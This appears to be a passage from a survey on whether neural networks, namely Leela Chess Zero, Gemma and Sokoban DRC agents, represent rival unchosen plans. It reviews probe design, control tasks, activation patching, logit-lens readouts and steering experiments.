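Suppose one layer of a chess network stores two features for every square. The *some-line* feature is 1 if the square is the target of a future move on any line the network has worked out. The *chosen-line* feature is 1 if the square is the target of a future move on the line the network favors. In the rook position, a network that holds both lines has the values (1, 1), in that order, on a7, where the rook goes after the bishop capture, and (1, 0) on a8, where it goes after the knight capture. An unrelated square such as c3 has (0, 0). This encoding makes the rival line as easy to read as possible.

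A linear probe computes a score for each square,

score = w_some · x_some + w_chosen · x_chosen + b,

and predicts a future move if the score is above zero. Many choices of weights separate the examples, and the maximum-margin probe is the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest example. To find it, one requires a score of at least 1 on every positive example and at most −1 on every negative one, and then takes the weights with the smallest w_some² + w_chosen².

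If the labels come from the chosen line, a7 is positive while a8 and c3 are negative:

w_some + w_chosen + b ≥ 1 (a7)

w_some + b ≤ −1 (a8)

b ≤ −1 (c3)

Subtracting the condition for a8 from the condition for a7 gives w_chosen ≥ 2. The smallest solution is w_chosen = 2, w_some = 0 and b = −1, so the probe puts no weight on the some-line feature and gives a8 the same score as c3. If the researcher relabels a8 as positive, its condition becomes w_some + b ≥ 1. Since b ≤ −1, w_some must be at least 2, and the smallest solution now puts all the weight on the some-line feature.

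| Training examples | w_some | w_chosen | Score on a7 | Score on a8 | Score on c3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival square labelled negative | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| No rival squares in the data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rival square labelled positive | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The middle row is closest to the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues, who filtered out positions with two good first moves. Without those positions, the some-line and chosen-line features always agree, so the probe splits its weight between them. Its score on a real rival square is then exactly zero, which is not evidence either way.

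In practice, a probe can still register the alternatives, because researchers usually penalize large weights. A logistic-regression probe with such a penalty keeps a small positive weight on the some-line feature, since two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one. It therefore scores a rival square a little above an unrelated one, although it still rejects the rival. Comparing the raw scores of rival and unrelated squares is easy and could reveal a signal that is missing from the predicted labels.

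The example also assumes that the network has already marked its favorite. In an earlier layer that contains only the some-line feature, a7 and a8 look identical, so a probe trained on the chosen line can at best give each 50%. The probe would seem poor even though the layer contains both lines. Low accuracy in early layers could therefore mean either that the network hasn't found the line yet or that it hasn't settled on one.

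### Labels that include the alternatives

Labeling the target squares of a chess engine's top three lines as positive, rather than only those of the best line, could still miss moves the network represents. The engine lists good moves, while the network may also represent tempting moves that are bad. If Leela uses its layers to analyze a sacrifice that fails, the engine's top three will probably not include it.

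The engine's lower-ranked lines are also less reliable than its first. Leela's tree search gives most of its visits to the moves it already rates highly, so its estimates for the others rest on far fewer positions. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela searched 60 million positions in a difficult puzzle, 92.5% of them after a single capture. It missed a forced checkmate that began with a different move, and found it only after the researchers supplied that move. The ranking can also reflect things other than strength. Sandmann and colleagues note that Leela has an optional term that favors shorter wins, so the longer of two winning lines can rank second for that reason alone.

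A stricter approach uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the unchosen branch. The network makes the same choice for both, so a probe that tracks the difference can't be reading the chosen line. Such pairs are hard to build in chess. To take a8 away from White's rook in the rook position, a researcher might add a black rook on c8. That rook would also guard e8, where the bishop capture threatens mate, so the chosen line would change too. Even in a clean pair, the inputs themselves differ, and the probe may be detecting that difference directly.

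The output format also matters. Jenner and colleagues' probe spreads 100% over the 64 squares, so if a7 and a8 are equally likely, each can get at most 50%. Separate yes/no outputs would let the probe give both a high probability, but they don't help if the labels still come from the chosen line. The probe in the worked example already has a yes/no output for every square and still misses the alternative. A yes for both squares also doesn't show which first move each belongs to.

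A further problem with yes/no probes on language models is that the prompt can supply the action being tested. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a given action is valid at a given point in a plan. It appends the action to the prompt and reads the activations on the action's words, so the probes show what the model computes about an action after reading it, but not whether the model would have considered that action unprompted.

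A probe's labels can also come from what the network might have done. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model reason through ten multiple-choice problems. At each point in the reasoning, they sampled many alternative continuations and recorded how often each final answer came up. A linear probe on the activations at that point predicted these proportions with an average error of 0.11, on a measure where 0 is perfect and always naming the most common answer scores 0.85. A control probe, trained on a different model's activations for the same text, had an error of 0.19, so some of the information seems to be specific to the model that does the reasoning. But ten problems is a small sample, and the labels record only the proportions of final answers. A model could encode "60% B, 40% D" without representing any of the reasoning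 that leads to D, just as a chess network could give the knight capture 35% by a rule of thumb.

Some researchers avoid training on labels for the alternatives. They break the activations down into many features, each inactive on almost all inputs, and then check what each feature responds to. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies this method to sentences that allow two readings up to a certain word. Features for both readings were active, with averages between 0.27 and 0.41, and the paper concludes that the models represent both. These averages are taken over many sentences, so the averaging problem described earlier applies to them.

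### Finding an alternative that the network never represented

Once the labels include alternatives, a flexible probe may compute the alternative line itself from input information preserved in the activations. Sion encountered several versions of this problem in the experiments on Gemma-4-31B-it.

In these experiments, the model read the rules of a small graph whose final states had rewards, and picked one of two first actions. A separate program solved every graph, so Sion knew which states were on the path the model rejected.

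Sion originally planned to probe for the final state of the unchosen branch. In all 300 pilot problems checked, this state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a probe could have found it by picking out the smallest number. Sion switched to the second state on the unchosen branch of a four-step graph. The model also had to be able to do the task, so Sion did not probe three other models that got only 55% to 61% of the two-step problems right. Gemma solved all 60 two-step problems and 48 of 60 four-step ones.

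The probe had the same bilinear form as the one for Leela. It compared the activations just before the answer with a vector for each of six candidate states. To succeed, it had to pick the right state in both problems of a related pair, which independent guessing would do for 1 pair in 36, or 2.8%. Sion fixed the probe, the baselines and the success criterion in advance and used the test set only once. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of the 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's answer instead of activations succeeded on 19.5%.

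This result doesn't show that Gemma represents nothing about the rejected path, because follow-up tests found that the probe also couldn't identify states on the chosen path or labels that appeared in the prompt. The probe built its vectors for the candidates only from the text of their labels, which were arbitrary names, and it couldn't match those vectors to anything in the activations.

Sion then represented each candidate by the activations at the point where the model reads that candidate's label. The probe on these activations got about 69% of pairs right but did worse than the elimination control.

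Sion built the matched problems to rule out elimination. They swap the rewarded chain and the dead end on the unchosen branch, and the rules that differ come late in the prompt. A language model's activations at a word depend only on the text up to that word, so the activations at both candidate labels are identical in the two problems, which Sion verified bit for bit. A decoder given only these activations and the model's answer must give the same output for both problems, so it can be right on only one. Accuracy above 50% would have to come from the activations just before the answer.

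Sion first planned to compare the share of pairs in which the probe got both problems right with a chance level of 25%. But a probe with no information might give opposite answers to the two problems, and it would then get both right half the time and both wrong the other half. In simulations of such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Sion replaced that test with accuracy on single problems, compared with 50%.

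The first probe trained on the matched problems failed its sensitivity check. It picked out the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates only 40% of the time, below the 80% Sion had required. With more training data it reached 89%. The improved probe scored near chance on the unchosen continuation (0.521, 95% interval 0.480 to 0.557, p = 0.18).

This is decent evidence against a strong signal of the unchosen continuation in the activations just before Gemma's answer. The probe read the chosen continuation with 75.6% accuracy, and if the unchosen one were as readable there, the score should have been clearly higher. The result is much weaker evidence about the model as a whole, for several reasons.

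- Sion probed only the last position before the answer. The model might work out the rejected path while reading the rules and pass on only a verdict.
- Sion picked the layer where the probe best read the first state of the *chosen* path. This guards against cherry-picking, but the rejected path might be easiest to read in another layer. Both sensitivity checks concerned the chosen path as well, so they don't show that the probe would detect an alternative stored in a different format.
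- The model did not need the information. Both chains start from the same branch, so swapping them leaves the reward available on that branch unchanged. A model that compared the two branches by their rewards could have forgotten which chain led to the reward.
- The signal may be small. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 groups of problems would detect a true advantage of two percentage points only about 35% of the time, and decided not to run it.

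The two accuracies also can't be compared cleanly, because the 75.6% for the chosen path includes problems in which the candidates' own activations could reveal the answer. The chosen candidates had identical activations in only 26 groups of problems, where the probe scored 71.2%. That still suggests that the chosen path is easier to read than the rejected one, but Sion selected this subset after seeing the data and treats the difference as a hypothesis.

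### Control tasks

Sion's baselines target specific shortcuts. A more general check measures how much a probe can learn on its own. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing each word's label. The gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task is its selectivity. They tested probes for parts of speech and for grammatical links between words on the language model ELMo.

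| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Grammatical links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The two probes for parts of speech are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer could have reached its accuracy largely by memorizing. The bilinear row matters for chess because Jenner and colleagues took the form of their probe from this paper. Their control, a copy of Leela with random weights, doesn't test how much the probe can memorize from the trained activations. A researcher could test that with a control task, for example by drawing one random third-move square for each possible first-move square and using it as the label in every puzzle with that first move.

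For rival lines, a shuffle would be more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one on probes that predict whether activations from a given point in a model's reasoning will help it solve a task. Early points help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognizing how early the activations came. The paper shuffles the labels among activations from the same point, and all 50 of its main probes beat the versions trained on shuffled labels. In chess, the same control would shuffle the rival line's third moves among positions where the rival line has the same first move. A probe that does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones has only learned which third moves tend to follow a given first move, such as a check on a8 after a capture on a4.

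*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task with random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real labels. By the usual standard this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that if the probe learned the random labels without help from the representation, it should be able to learn them from any representation, so a high control score may partly reflect what the representation contains. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but it isn't conclusive.

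Two other checks are common in planning research. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) tests whether language models represent a layout before they write code that draws a picture. Because a prompt like "a house on a hill" already implies where things go, the paper reports how much better a probe predicts the layout than a baseline that sees only the words of the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) predicts an agent's next steps in a maze with probes of one, two and four layers. If the probes were solving the maze themselves, larger ones should do better, but after the model had reasoned about the maze, the two-layer probe did better than the four-layer one. For longer sequences of steps, which matter most for rival lines, only the larger probes had much success, so they may have been working out the steps themselves.

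### Readable and used

Even a probe that passes every control may not be detecting planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's outputs far ahead, but the task requires no planning.

A network can also contain the right alternative and not act on it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model picked the wrong value from several candidates. In one setting, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of these trials, about 37 times as often as chance. A chess network might likewise hold a rival line that a probe could read from the final layer but that has no influence on the move.

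Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far a probe's signal can diverge from the model's behavior. They took a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and broke the activations down into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe reads them, and again by how sensitive the model's own answer of "true" or "false" is to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Removing features that the lists shared changed the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The shared features were expected to have more effect, since the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer. The 6% figure is more informative, because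 removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones did.

A network can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision networks that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the parts of the image that contain the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the same parts, but patching them no longer changed the answer. If a chess network stores a rival line the way those middle layers store the count, a probe will miss it whatever labels the researcher uses, and only an intervention on squares like a8 will find it.

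## Two rival lines in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues demonstrated look-ahead on puzzles with a single good line, so their experiments could not have found a second. Cruz instead searched the Lichess collection for positions where Leela rates its top two first moves almost equally and predicts a clear continuation after each.

### Choosing puzzles with two lines

Cruz calls the more likely first move and its continuation branch A, and the less likely one branch B. In the rook position, the bishop line would be branch A and the knight line branch B. A puzzle had to meet these conditions:

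- Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either first move, Leela gives one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gives one third move at least 70%.
- One of the two lines is the puzzle's solution, which is three moves long and does not end in checkmate.
- The two first moves and the two third moves land on four different squares, and neither third move lands where an opponent's reply does.
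- The weak network that Jenner and colleagues used as a filter gives the solution's first move less than 5% and the opponent's reply more than 70%.

As in the original study, the 70% conditions ensure that there is one definite future move to patch. Cruz left out checkmates because Leela seemed to behave differently whenever a checkmate in two was a likely option, even if it wasn't the most likely one.

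Around 600 of the 4,062,423 puzzles met the conditions. Cruz sorted them by which moves share a target square and reports results for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. In the group of 71, as in the rook position, the opponent's reply lands on the same square in both lines (h6 in the rook position) and all the other squares differ. The rook position would probably have failed the last condition, since even a weak network takes an undefended bishop.

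In the original study, the altered boards used for patching only had to make the best move worse. Cruz required boards on which both first moves stay legal but Leela rates them much lower, so that overwriting a square can remove information about either line.

### Patching the squares of both lines

Patching the first-move square of either branch consistently raised the odds of the other branch's first move. Patching the third-move square of either branch often did the same. In the rook position, this would mean that overwriting a8 makes the bishop capture more likely and overwriting a7 makes the knight capture more likely.

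The first-move result is weak evidence, since it would appear even if Leela only scored first moves. The third-move result is much stronger, because the output stage doesn't use a8 to score either capture. If overwriting a8 changes the odds, some layer must have carried information from a8 to a square the output stage does use.

Even so, the bishop capture may gain only because probabilities sum to one. Suppose that overwriting a8 lowers the knight capture's score by δ and leaves all other scores alone. If p_B is the knight capture's probability and r is the combined probability of all moves other than the two captures, the bishop capture's log odds rise by

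ln[(p_B + r) / (p_B · e^(−δ) + r)].

With 60% for the bishop capture, 35% for the knight capture, 5% for everything else and δ = 1, the rise is 0.81, and the bishop capture goes from 60% to 77% even though nothing about the bishop line has changed. Cruz's result is therefore evidence that Leela uses the rival's continuation to score the rival, but it doesn't show that the rival line affects the favored move's own score. A network that scored each first move by its own continuation and compared the scores only when converting them to probabilities would give the same result.

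Nonspecific damage from patching a8 is a less likely explanation. The altered boards make both first moves worse, so if the patch simply spread information from a bad position, it should tend to weaken both. The bishop capture can gain only if the patch weakens the knight capture considerably more.

In the interview with Jenner, Filan had suggested a similar test: blocking the network's planned knight checkmate to see if it switches to a rook checkmate. Cruz's patches come close to this in positions without checkmates, but they measure a shift in the odds, which may not change the move Leela plays.

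The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line. Cruz attributes this largely to the probability already being split between two moves. He also notes that in half to two thirds of the puzzles, the two lines' first moves still had noticeably different probabilities, which may have weakened the effects further. The effects were strongest in the groups of puzzles where head L12H12 matters most.

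### Separate connections for each line

The head L12H12 carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Cruz zeroed individual attention weights in this head to see which connections mattered when there were two lines. Where the opponent's reply in both lines was a capture on the first move's square, the head carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but Cruz saw no significant flow from the third move of one line to the first move of the other. If the rook position behaved the same way, information would go from a7 to e7 and from a8 to a4, but not from a8 to e7.

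This bears on binding because if Leela had only marked a7 and a8 as important squares, that wouldn't explain why the information on a8 goes to one capture and not the other. However, the head might not need a stored label to do this. A rook on e7 can reach a7 in one move but not a8, so the network could use the rules of movement alone to exclude a8 from the bishop line.

The head also mainly supported the puzzle's solution when Leela preferred the other first move, again provided that the opponent's reply was a capture on the first move's square. In those positions, the best-known part of Leela's look-ahead mechanism was mainly supporting a line that Leela ranked second.

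The separation broke down in a few positions with two checkmates. Cruz wanted puzzles where both of Leela's top moves lead to checkmate in two and the opponent's reply captures on the first move's square. He found none among the four million Lichess puzzles, so he built some by hand. In one, Leela chose neither checkmate, and L12H12 connected the relevant squares only weakly. When he changed the position to make the competing rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the checkmates and the connections became much stronger. But the head also connected the third move of each line with the first move of the other. Leela may never have seen such positions in training, so it's unclear how far these results apply to its usual behavior.

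### Whether both lines are present in the same position

Cruz's figures are averages over the puzzles in a group, so the averaging problem described earlier applies to them. If Leela held only line A in half of a group's puzzles and only line B in the other half, both average effects would still be positive, but each would be about half as large as in the puzzles where it occurs. Cruz found small average effects, which fit this explanation as well as his.

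The within-line connections of L12H12 have the same problem, because the head might serve line A in some puzzles and line B in others. Counting the puzzles where patching A's third move hurts A's first move and patching B's third move also hurts B's first move would settle this, with no experiments beyond those Cruz ran. If many puzzles showed both effects in the same layer, that would be strong evidence for parallel lines.

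Cruz concludes that Leela considers several move sequences simultaneously. The abstract of the version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* makes a slightly milder claim, also found in the preprint's abstract, that the network considers multiple possible sequences "rather than focusing on a single line of play". The averages support this claim fairly well if it means that Leela can represent the continuation of either move, but they don't establish that it represents both in one forward pass.

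Cruz selected positions where Leela gives its top moves similar probabilities, so even a favorable count would apply only to such positions. Where Leela gives one move 95%, it may well represent only that line.

### Separate features for the top two moves

More recent work on another Leela network avoids the averaging problem, but only for first moves. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, which has 15 layers, like the network in Cruz's experiments, but represents each square with 1,024 numbers. They trained simpler replacements for its attention and feed-forward parts. Each replacement breaks the computation into 16,384 features per layer, only 30 of which are active on any square. For a given move, they removed active features one at a time, measured how much the move's probability changed, and kept the 100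 most influential features.

They then compared these sets for the two likeliest moves in the same position. On average, 7.05% of the features in either set were in both, or about 13 of each set's 100. This overlap was 8.39% in positions where the top two moves were close, 1.63% where one was clearly ahead, and 0.17% for randomly drawn features. Removing a feature also affected later features in the same set much more than those in the other. In positions with a clear favorite, the average effect was 67.1% within the same set and 1.8% on the other.

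Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning across candidate moves. It fits the case of scored first moves, since each candidate gets its score from mostly separate features in the same forward pass. It is little evidence about lines of play, because the method selects the most influential features for any move, and would do so even for a move that the network scores by a rule of thumb. Some of the separation comes from the network's design. The network computes a move's score from the activations on the move's source and target squares, so two moves with different squares tend to depend on different features near the output.

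In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave that move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for another queen capture. They found a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook and copied its activation to h7, as if a rook defended the pawn. The checkmate's probability fell to 9.3%. The network was therefore using information about the defense of h7 to score a move that it did not rank first. But checkmate ends the game, so this position can't show a rival line of several moves.

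### Reading out a move after every layer

Sandmann and colleagues also studied candidate moves that Leela doesn't play, but they started by examining individual layers. To find the move with the highest probability at a given layer, they skipped the later layers by setting the output of every attention and feed-forward part in them to zero. They kept the steps that rescale the activations after each part, because in Leela these act on everything passed to the next layer. The usual output stage then turned the result into a probability for each legal move. Language model researchers call this technique the logit lens.

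The readouts are meaningful enough to play chess. In a tournament between readouts from Leela's layers, which are numbered 0 to 14, layer 0 reached a rating of 609, layer 5 reached 993, layer 11 reached 1,117 and layer 13 reached 1,670, against 2,268 for the full network. Strength hardly improves in the middle layers and rises steeply at the end. The ranking of moves in the early and middle layers has almost no correlation with the final ranking, and the probabilities are about as spread out in the middle layers as at the end. Leela therefore keeps reordering the moves rather than gradually sharpening a vague initial preference.

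One puzzle illustrates this. Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3, after which a white pawn takes the knight and a rook gives checkmate on h6. These are the readout's probabilities for three of Black's possible first moves:

| Layer | Knight to g3 (solution) | Queen check on g1 | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26.7% | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 | 19.0% | 49.0% | 9.4% |
| 11 | 39.1% | 22.4% | 28.3% |
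| 12 | 28.0% | 2.7% | 51.7% |
| 13 | 49.2% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| Final | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Several first moves have substantial scores in the same layer for the same position, so this result isn't an artifact of averaging over puzzles. But the output stage converts any activations into probabilities for all the legal moves, so it would always produce a list of scores. The readout doesn't show that later layers use them.

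It can also score a future move as if it were available now. Sandmann and colleagues describe the rook move to h6 as a separate idea that puts pressure on the white king, but the same rook also moves to h6 at the end of the winning line. By layer 12, the activations on h6 may mark it as the target of the third move. The output stage has no way to account for a move coming two moves later, so it could turn that information into a high score for playing the rook move immediately. If so, the 51.7% partly reflects the continuation of the knight sacrifice rather than a rival to it.

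### Forgotten puzzles

In this example, the final output favors the solution. In many other puzzles, a middle layer favors the solution but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and found them in every Leela network they checked. They applied the filters from the original look-ahead study, but kept the puzzles Leela forgets instead of those it solves. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves have been played. This left 8,648 puzzles in which Leela can follow the winning line but doesn't start it.

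The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela instead plays a quiet move, one without a capture or a check. Almost half of the solutions end in checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main look-ahead experiments on these puzzles, following the solution that Leela does not play.

- Patching the solution's third-move square lowered the log odds of its first move much more than patching other squares did, in the same middle and late layers as in puzzles that Leela solves.
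- Zeroing the single L12H12 weight from the third move's square to the first move's lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6%, this one weight mattered more than the head's other 4,095 together.
- The bilinear probe could read the solution's third move in most of these puzzles, as described earlier.

In one forgotten checkmate in two, zeroing the weight lowered the solution's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Stronger evidence comes from puzzles where patching indicated look-ahead and the solution was still the top move after layer 13. In 29.9% of them, zeroing the weight removed the solution from first place, so the continuation was helping to keep it there before the last layer dropped it.

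These results are the best evidence so far that Leela can represent and use the continuation of a first move it does not play.

In 63.4% of the puzzles, however, Leela dropped the solution from first place only in its final feed-forward part, so the experiments mostly followed a line that Leela still favored. The other 36.6% are more informative about rival lines, because the solution lost first place earlier. If the probe and the patches worked equally well on those puzzles in the layers after the drop, Leela would be keeping a line that it had already ranked below another.

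Leela also doesn't seem to drop the solution by comparing two lines. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head, applied separately to the positions after each move, rates the position after the solution higher than the position after Leela's choice. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the tree search that produces Leela's training targets, and it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the solution. Training on these positions would therefore have favored the solution.

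### Steering Leela back to the solution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favor safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in many puzzles. To test this, they used hand-written evaluation terms, such as king safety and threats, from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine. For each layer, they calculated how much each term would change on average if Leela picked its move according to that layer's probabilities. Early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

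They then tried to reverse the shift. Using positions from ordinary games, they calculated the direction in the activations that increases the weight Leela places on a given term, and subtracted it during the forward pass. The best intervention reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats after layer 13. At the best strength, it raised the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. On the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7%. Subtracting random directions had a much smaller effect.

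The 71.7% is good evidence that a preference for safe play helps to suppress the solution, but weaker evidence that Leela had stored the winning line. The same intervention also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles for which the readout showed no solution at any layer. Puzzles reward sacrifices and checks, so a push toward aggressive moves will sometimes produce the right one by itself. But the intervention recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the same collection, nearly twice the rate. Only one layer remains after layer 13, which leaves Leela little room to work out a winning line from scratch, so in many of these puzzles it had probably already done most of the computation.

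### The continuation of the move Leela played

All three look-ahead experiments look for the moves of the solution. To find two rival lines in a forgotten puzzle, a researcher would also have to show that the activations contain the continuation of the move Leela played instead. That is harder to test because this move is usually quiet, and the opponent often has several reasonable replies to a quiet move, so there may be no particular third move to look for.

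Cruz's selection rules could help avoid this problem. One could keep only the forgotten puzzles where Leela gives at least 70% probability to one reply after its own move and at least 70% to one third move after that, and where the two lines use different squares. Patching both third-move squares in the same puzzle would show whether Leela uses both lines. The subset might be small, but it would be drawn from 8,648 puzzles and would not consist only of near-ties.

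## Rival box routes in Sokoban agents

Nobody seems to have counted how often Leela's activations contain two complete lines in the same position. Researchers can look for rival plans more directly in Sokoban, because they can read an agent's state square by square after every tick. The equivalent of a chess line is the route along which the agent will push a box. Two routes are rivals only if they are for the same box, since routes for different boxes are parts of one plan.

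### The DRC agent

The best-studied Sokoban agents are Deep Repeated ConvLSTMs (DRCs), an architecture designed by Guez and colleagues. They rival MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches with a learned model of the game, although their designers gave them no such model. Guez and colleagues cited three signs that a DRC plans: it benefited from extra computing time, learned from relatively little data, and could handle more boxes than it had seen in training. This evidence is all behavioral, so it doesn't show what the agent represents.

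In the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, each layer updates a square's 32 numbers from the 3 by 3 block of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. One update can therefore carry information about a box only one square further. The third layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so three layers and three ticks make nine updates before each move. A rough summary of the whole board also enters at every tick, but a detailed route has to grow from square to square, which lets researchers watch it form.

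Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent with the same layout and showed it the starting position several times before letting it move. With six of these "thinking steps", the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved rose by 4.7 percentage points, to 81.3%. They also found that the agent often gives itself extra time by walking in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps. The decoded plan is worse than usual at the start of such a circle and improves faster than usual during it. The agent may be using the extra time to choose between two routes, or it may still be extending its only route to the target.

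### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues call the label described earlier, the direction in which the next box will leave a square, *box push direction*. They also trained probes for *agent approach direction*, the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square. Each label is "never" if the event it describes won't happen again in the episode. The table gives F1 scores for the four directions. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

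| Label | Second layer, one square | Raw board, one square | Raw board, 3 by 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0 to 0.31 | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| Agent approach direction | 0.82 to 0.83 | 0 to 0.23 | 0.33 to 0.35 |

Probes predicted the agent's future pushes far better from its internal state than from the board. Adding neighboring squares to the probes' input improved them only a little, so most of the information about each square is in the agent's state at that square.

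Bush and colleagues draw the push direction that their probe predicts for each square, and the arrows mostly link boxes to targets. They base everything they report about how plans form on these drawings, which are badly suited to showing rival routes. The probe gives one answer per square, so it can show only one of two rival routes on the box's own square, where the routes must split. It also learned in training to answer "never" along a rejected route.

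### Routes that grow together and routes that replace each other

Bush and colleagues describe the agent as planning in parallel and as evaluating its plans, but they base these descriptions on different examples.

The evidence for parallel planning is five levels in which several parts of the plan grow during the same tick. In one, routes grow backward from the two topmost targets at once. In another, they grow from the two targets at the bottom. The routes that the researchers identify lead to different targets and so serve different boxes, and none of the examples shows two routes for one box. This is good evidence that the network can extend several plan parts at once, which is unsurprising because it applies the same update to every square.

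The evidence that the agent evaluates routes comes from five other levels in which a longer route replaces a shorter one. In one, a short route appears at the first tick that takes a box down into a corridor, where it would cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the following ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces it. In another level, the shortest route appears after the first tick, and a longer one replaces it from the second tick on.

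In those two levels, the researchers decoded the plan at every tick of the first two steps. They describe one route replacing another and report no tick with both. In the other three, they show only the last tick of each step, so a brief overlap would not appear. They also decoded only one layer per example. They note that extra pieces sometimes appear temporarily in a single layer's plan, so a rival route could be present in a layer they did not show.

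Some levels come closer to a rivalry. In one, the routes of two boxes lead to the same target for the first three ticks. One box can reach no other target, and over the next two ticks the other box gets a new route. The two original routes cannot both be completed, but each box still has only one route. In another level, a box first has a route toward the lower right, then connects to a route that had grown separately, starting from the target at the top left. For a few ticks, the state may have held two partial routes for that box, although one did not yet reach it.

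In another set of levels, a single box has two possible first pushes. It stands at the entrance of a corridor that contains another box and target. Pushing it onto the target next to it blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push it aside instead. The agent solves at least half of these levels without extra thinking time when the corridor is two squares long, but needs three thinking steps to do so when it is fourteen squares long. The decoded plan starts with the bad push and changes to the good one when a path planned backward from the far end of the corridor reaches the entrance. The agent therefore seems to consider the two pushes one after the other, and to plan the good one only after finding that it needs the corridor open.

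Bush and colleagues also changed the walls partway through a level. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the agent formed another over the following steps. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five levels they show and stayed the same in two. They conjecture that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops looking for others. If that is right, rival routes should be rare once a box has a connected route.

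### Steering a box onto the other route

Each "Box-Shortcut" level has a fourth box that the agent can push to a target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. Bush and colleagues added the probe's "never" vector to the state at the squares of the short route, and added the vector for the first push of the long route at the box's square. The agent then took the long route in 56% to 81% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 4% to 32% for vectors from untrained probes.

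The intervention shows that the agent uses these representations, but not that it had already represented the long route. The network may have built that route only after the added vector pointed the box in the new direction.

Taufeeque and colleagues objected that these handcrafted levels require little long-term planning. They ran a similar intervention on standard hard levels, and it changed the direction of a box as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

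They also looked for rival plans. In one level, their probe first predicted that a box would go down and then right, and later predicted the route the box actually took. They read this as some evidence that the network considers several plans, but found no evidence of "multiple *simultaneous* plan representations" and no mechanism for choosing between plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search.

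Their probes had little chance of finding rival routes. They had the same limits as those of Bush and colleagues. The training data also left out the first five steps of every episode because the plan is still forming then, which is when rival routes are most likely to exist.

### Channels that store a push direction

A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team examined the activations directly instead of using probes. Each layer keeps 32 numbers per square. Each of these forms a channel, which can be drawn as a map of the board, and the three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected all of them and found 20 in which a strong value on a square means that a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions.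 They call these 59 the path channels.

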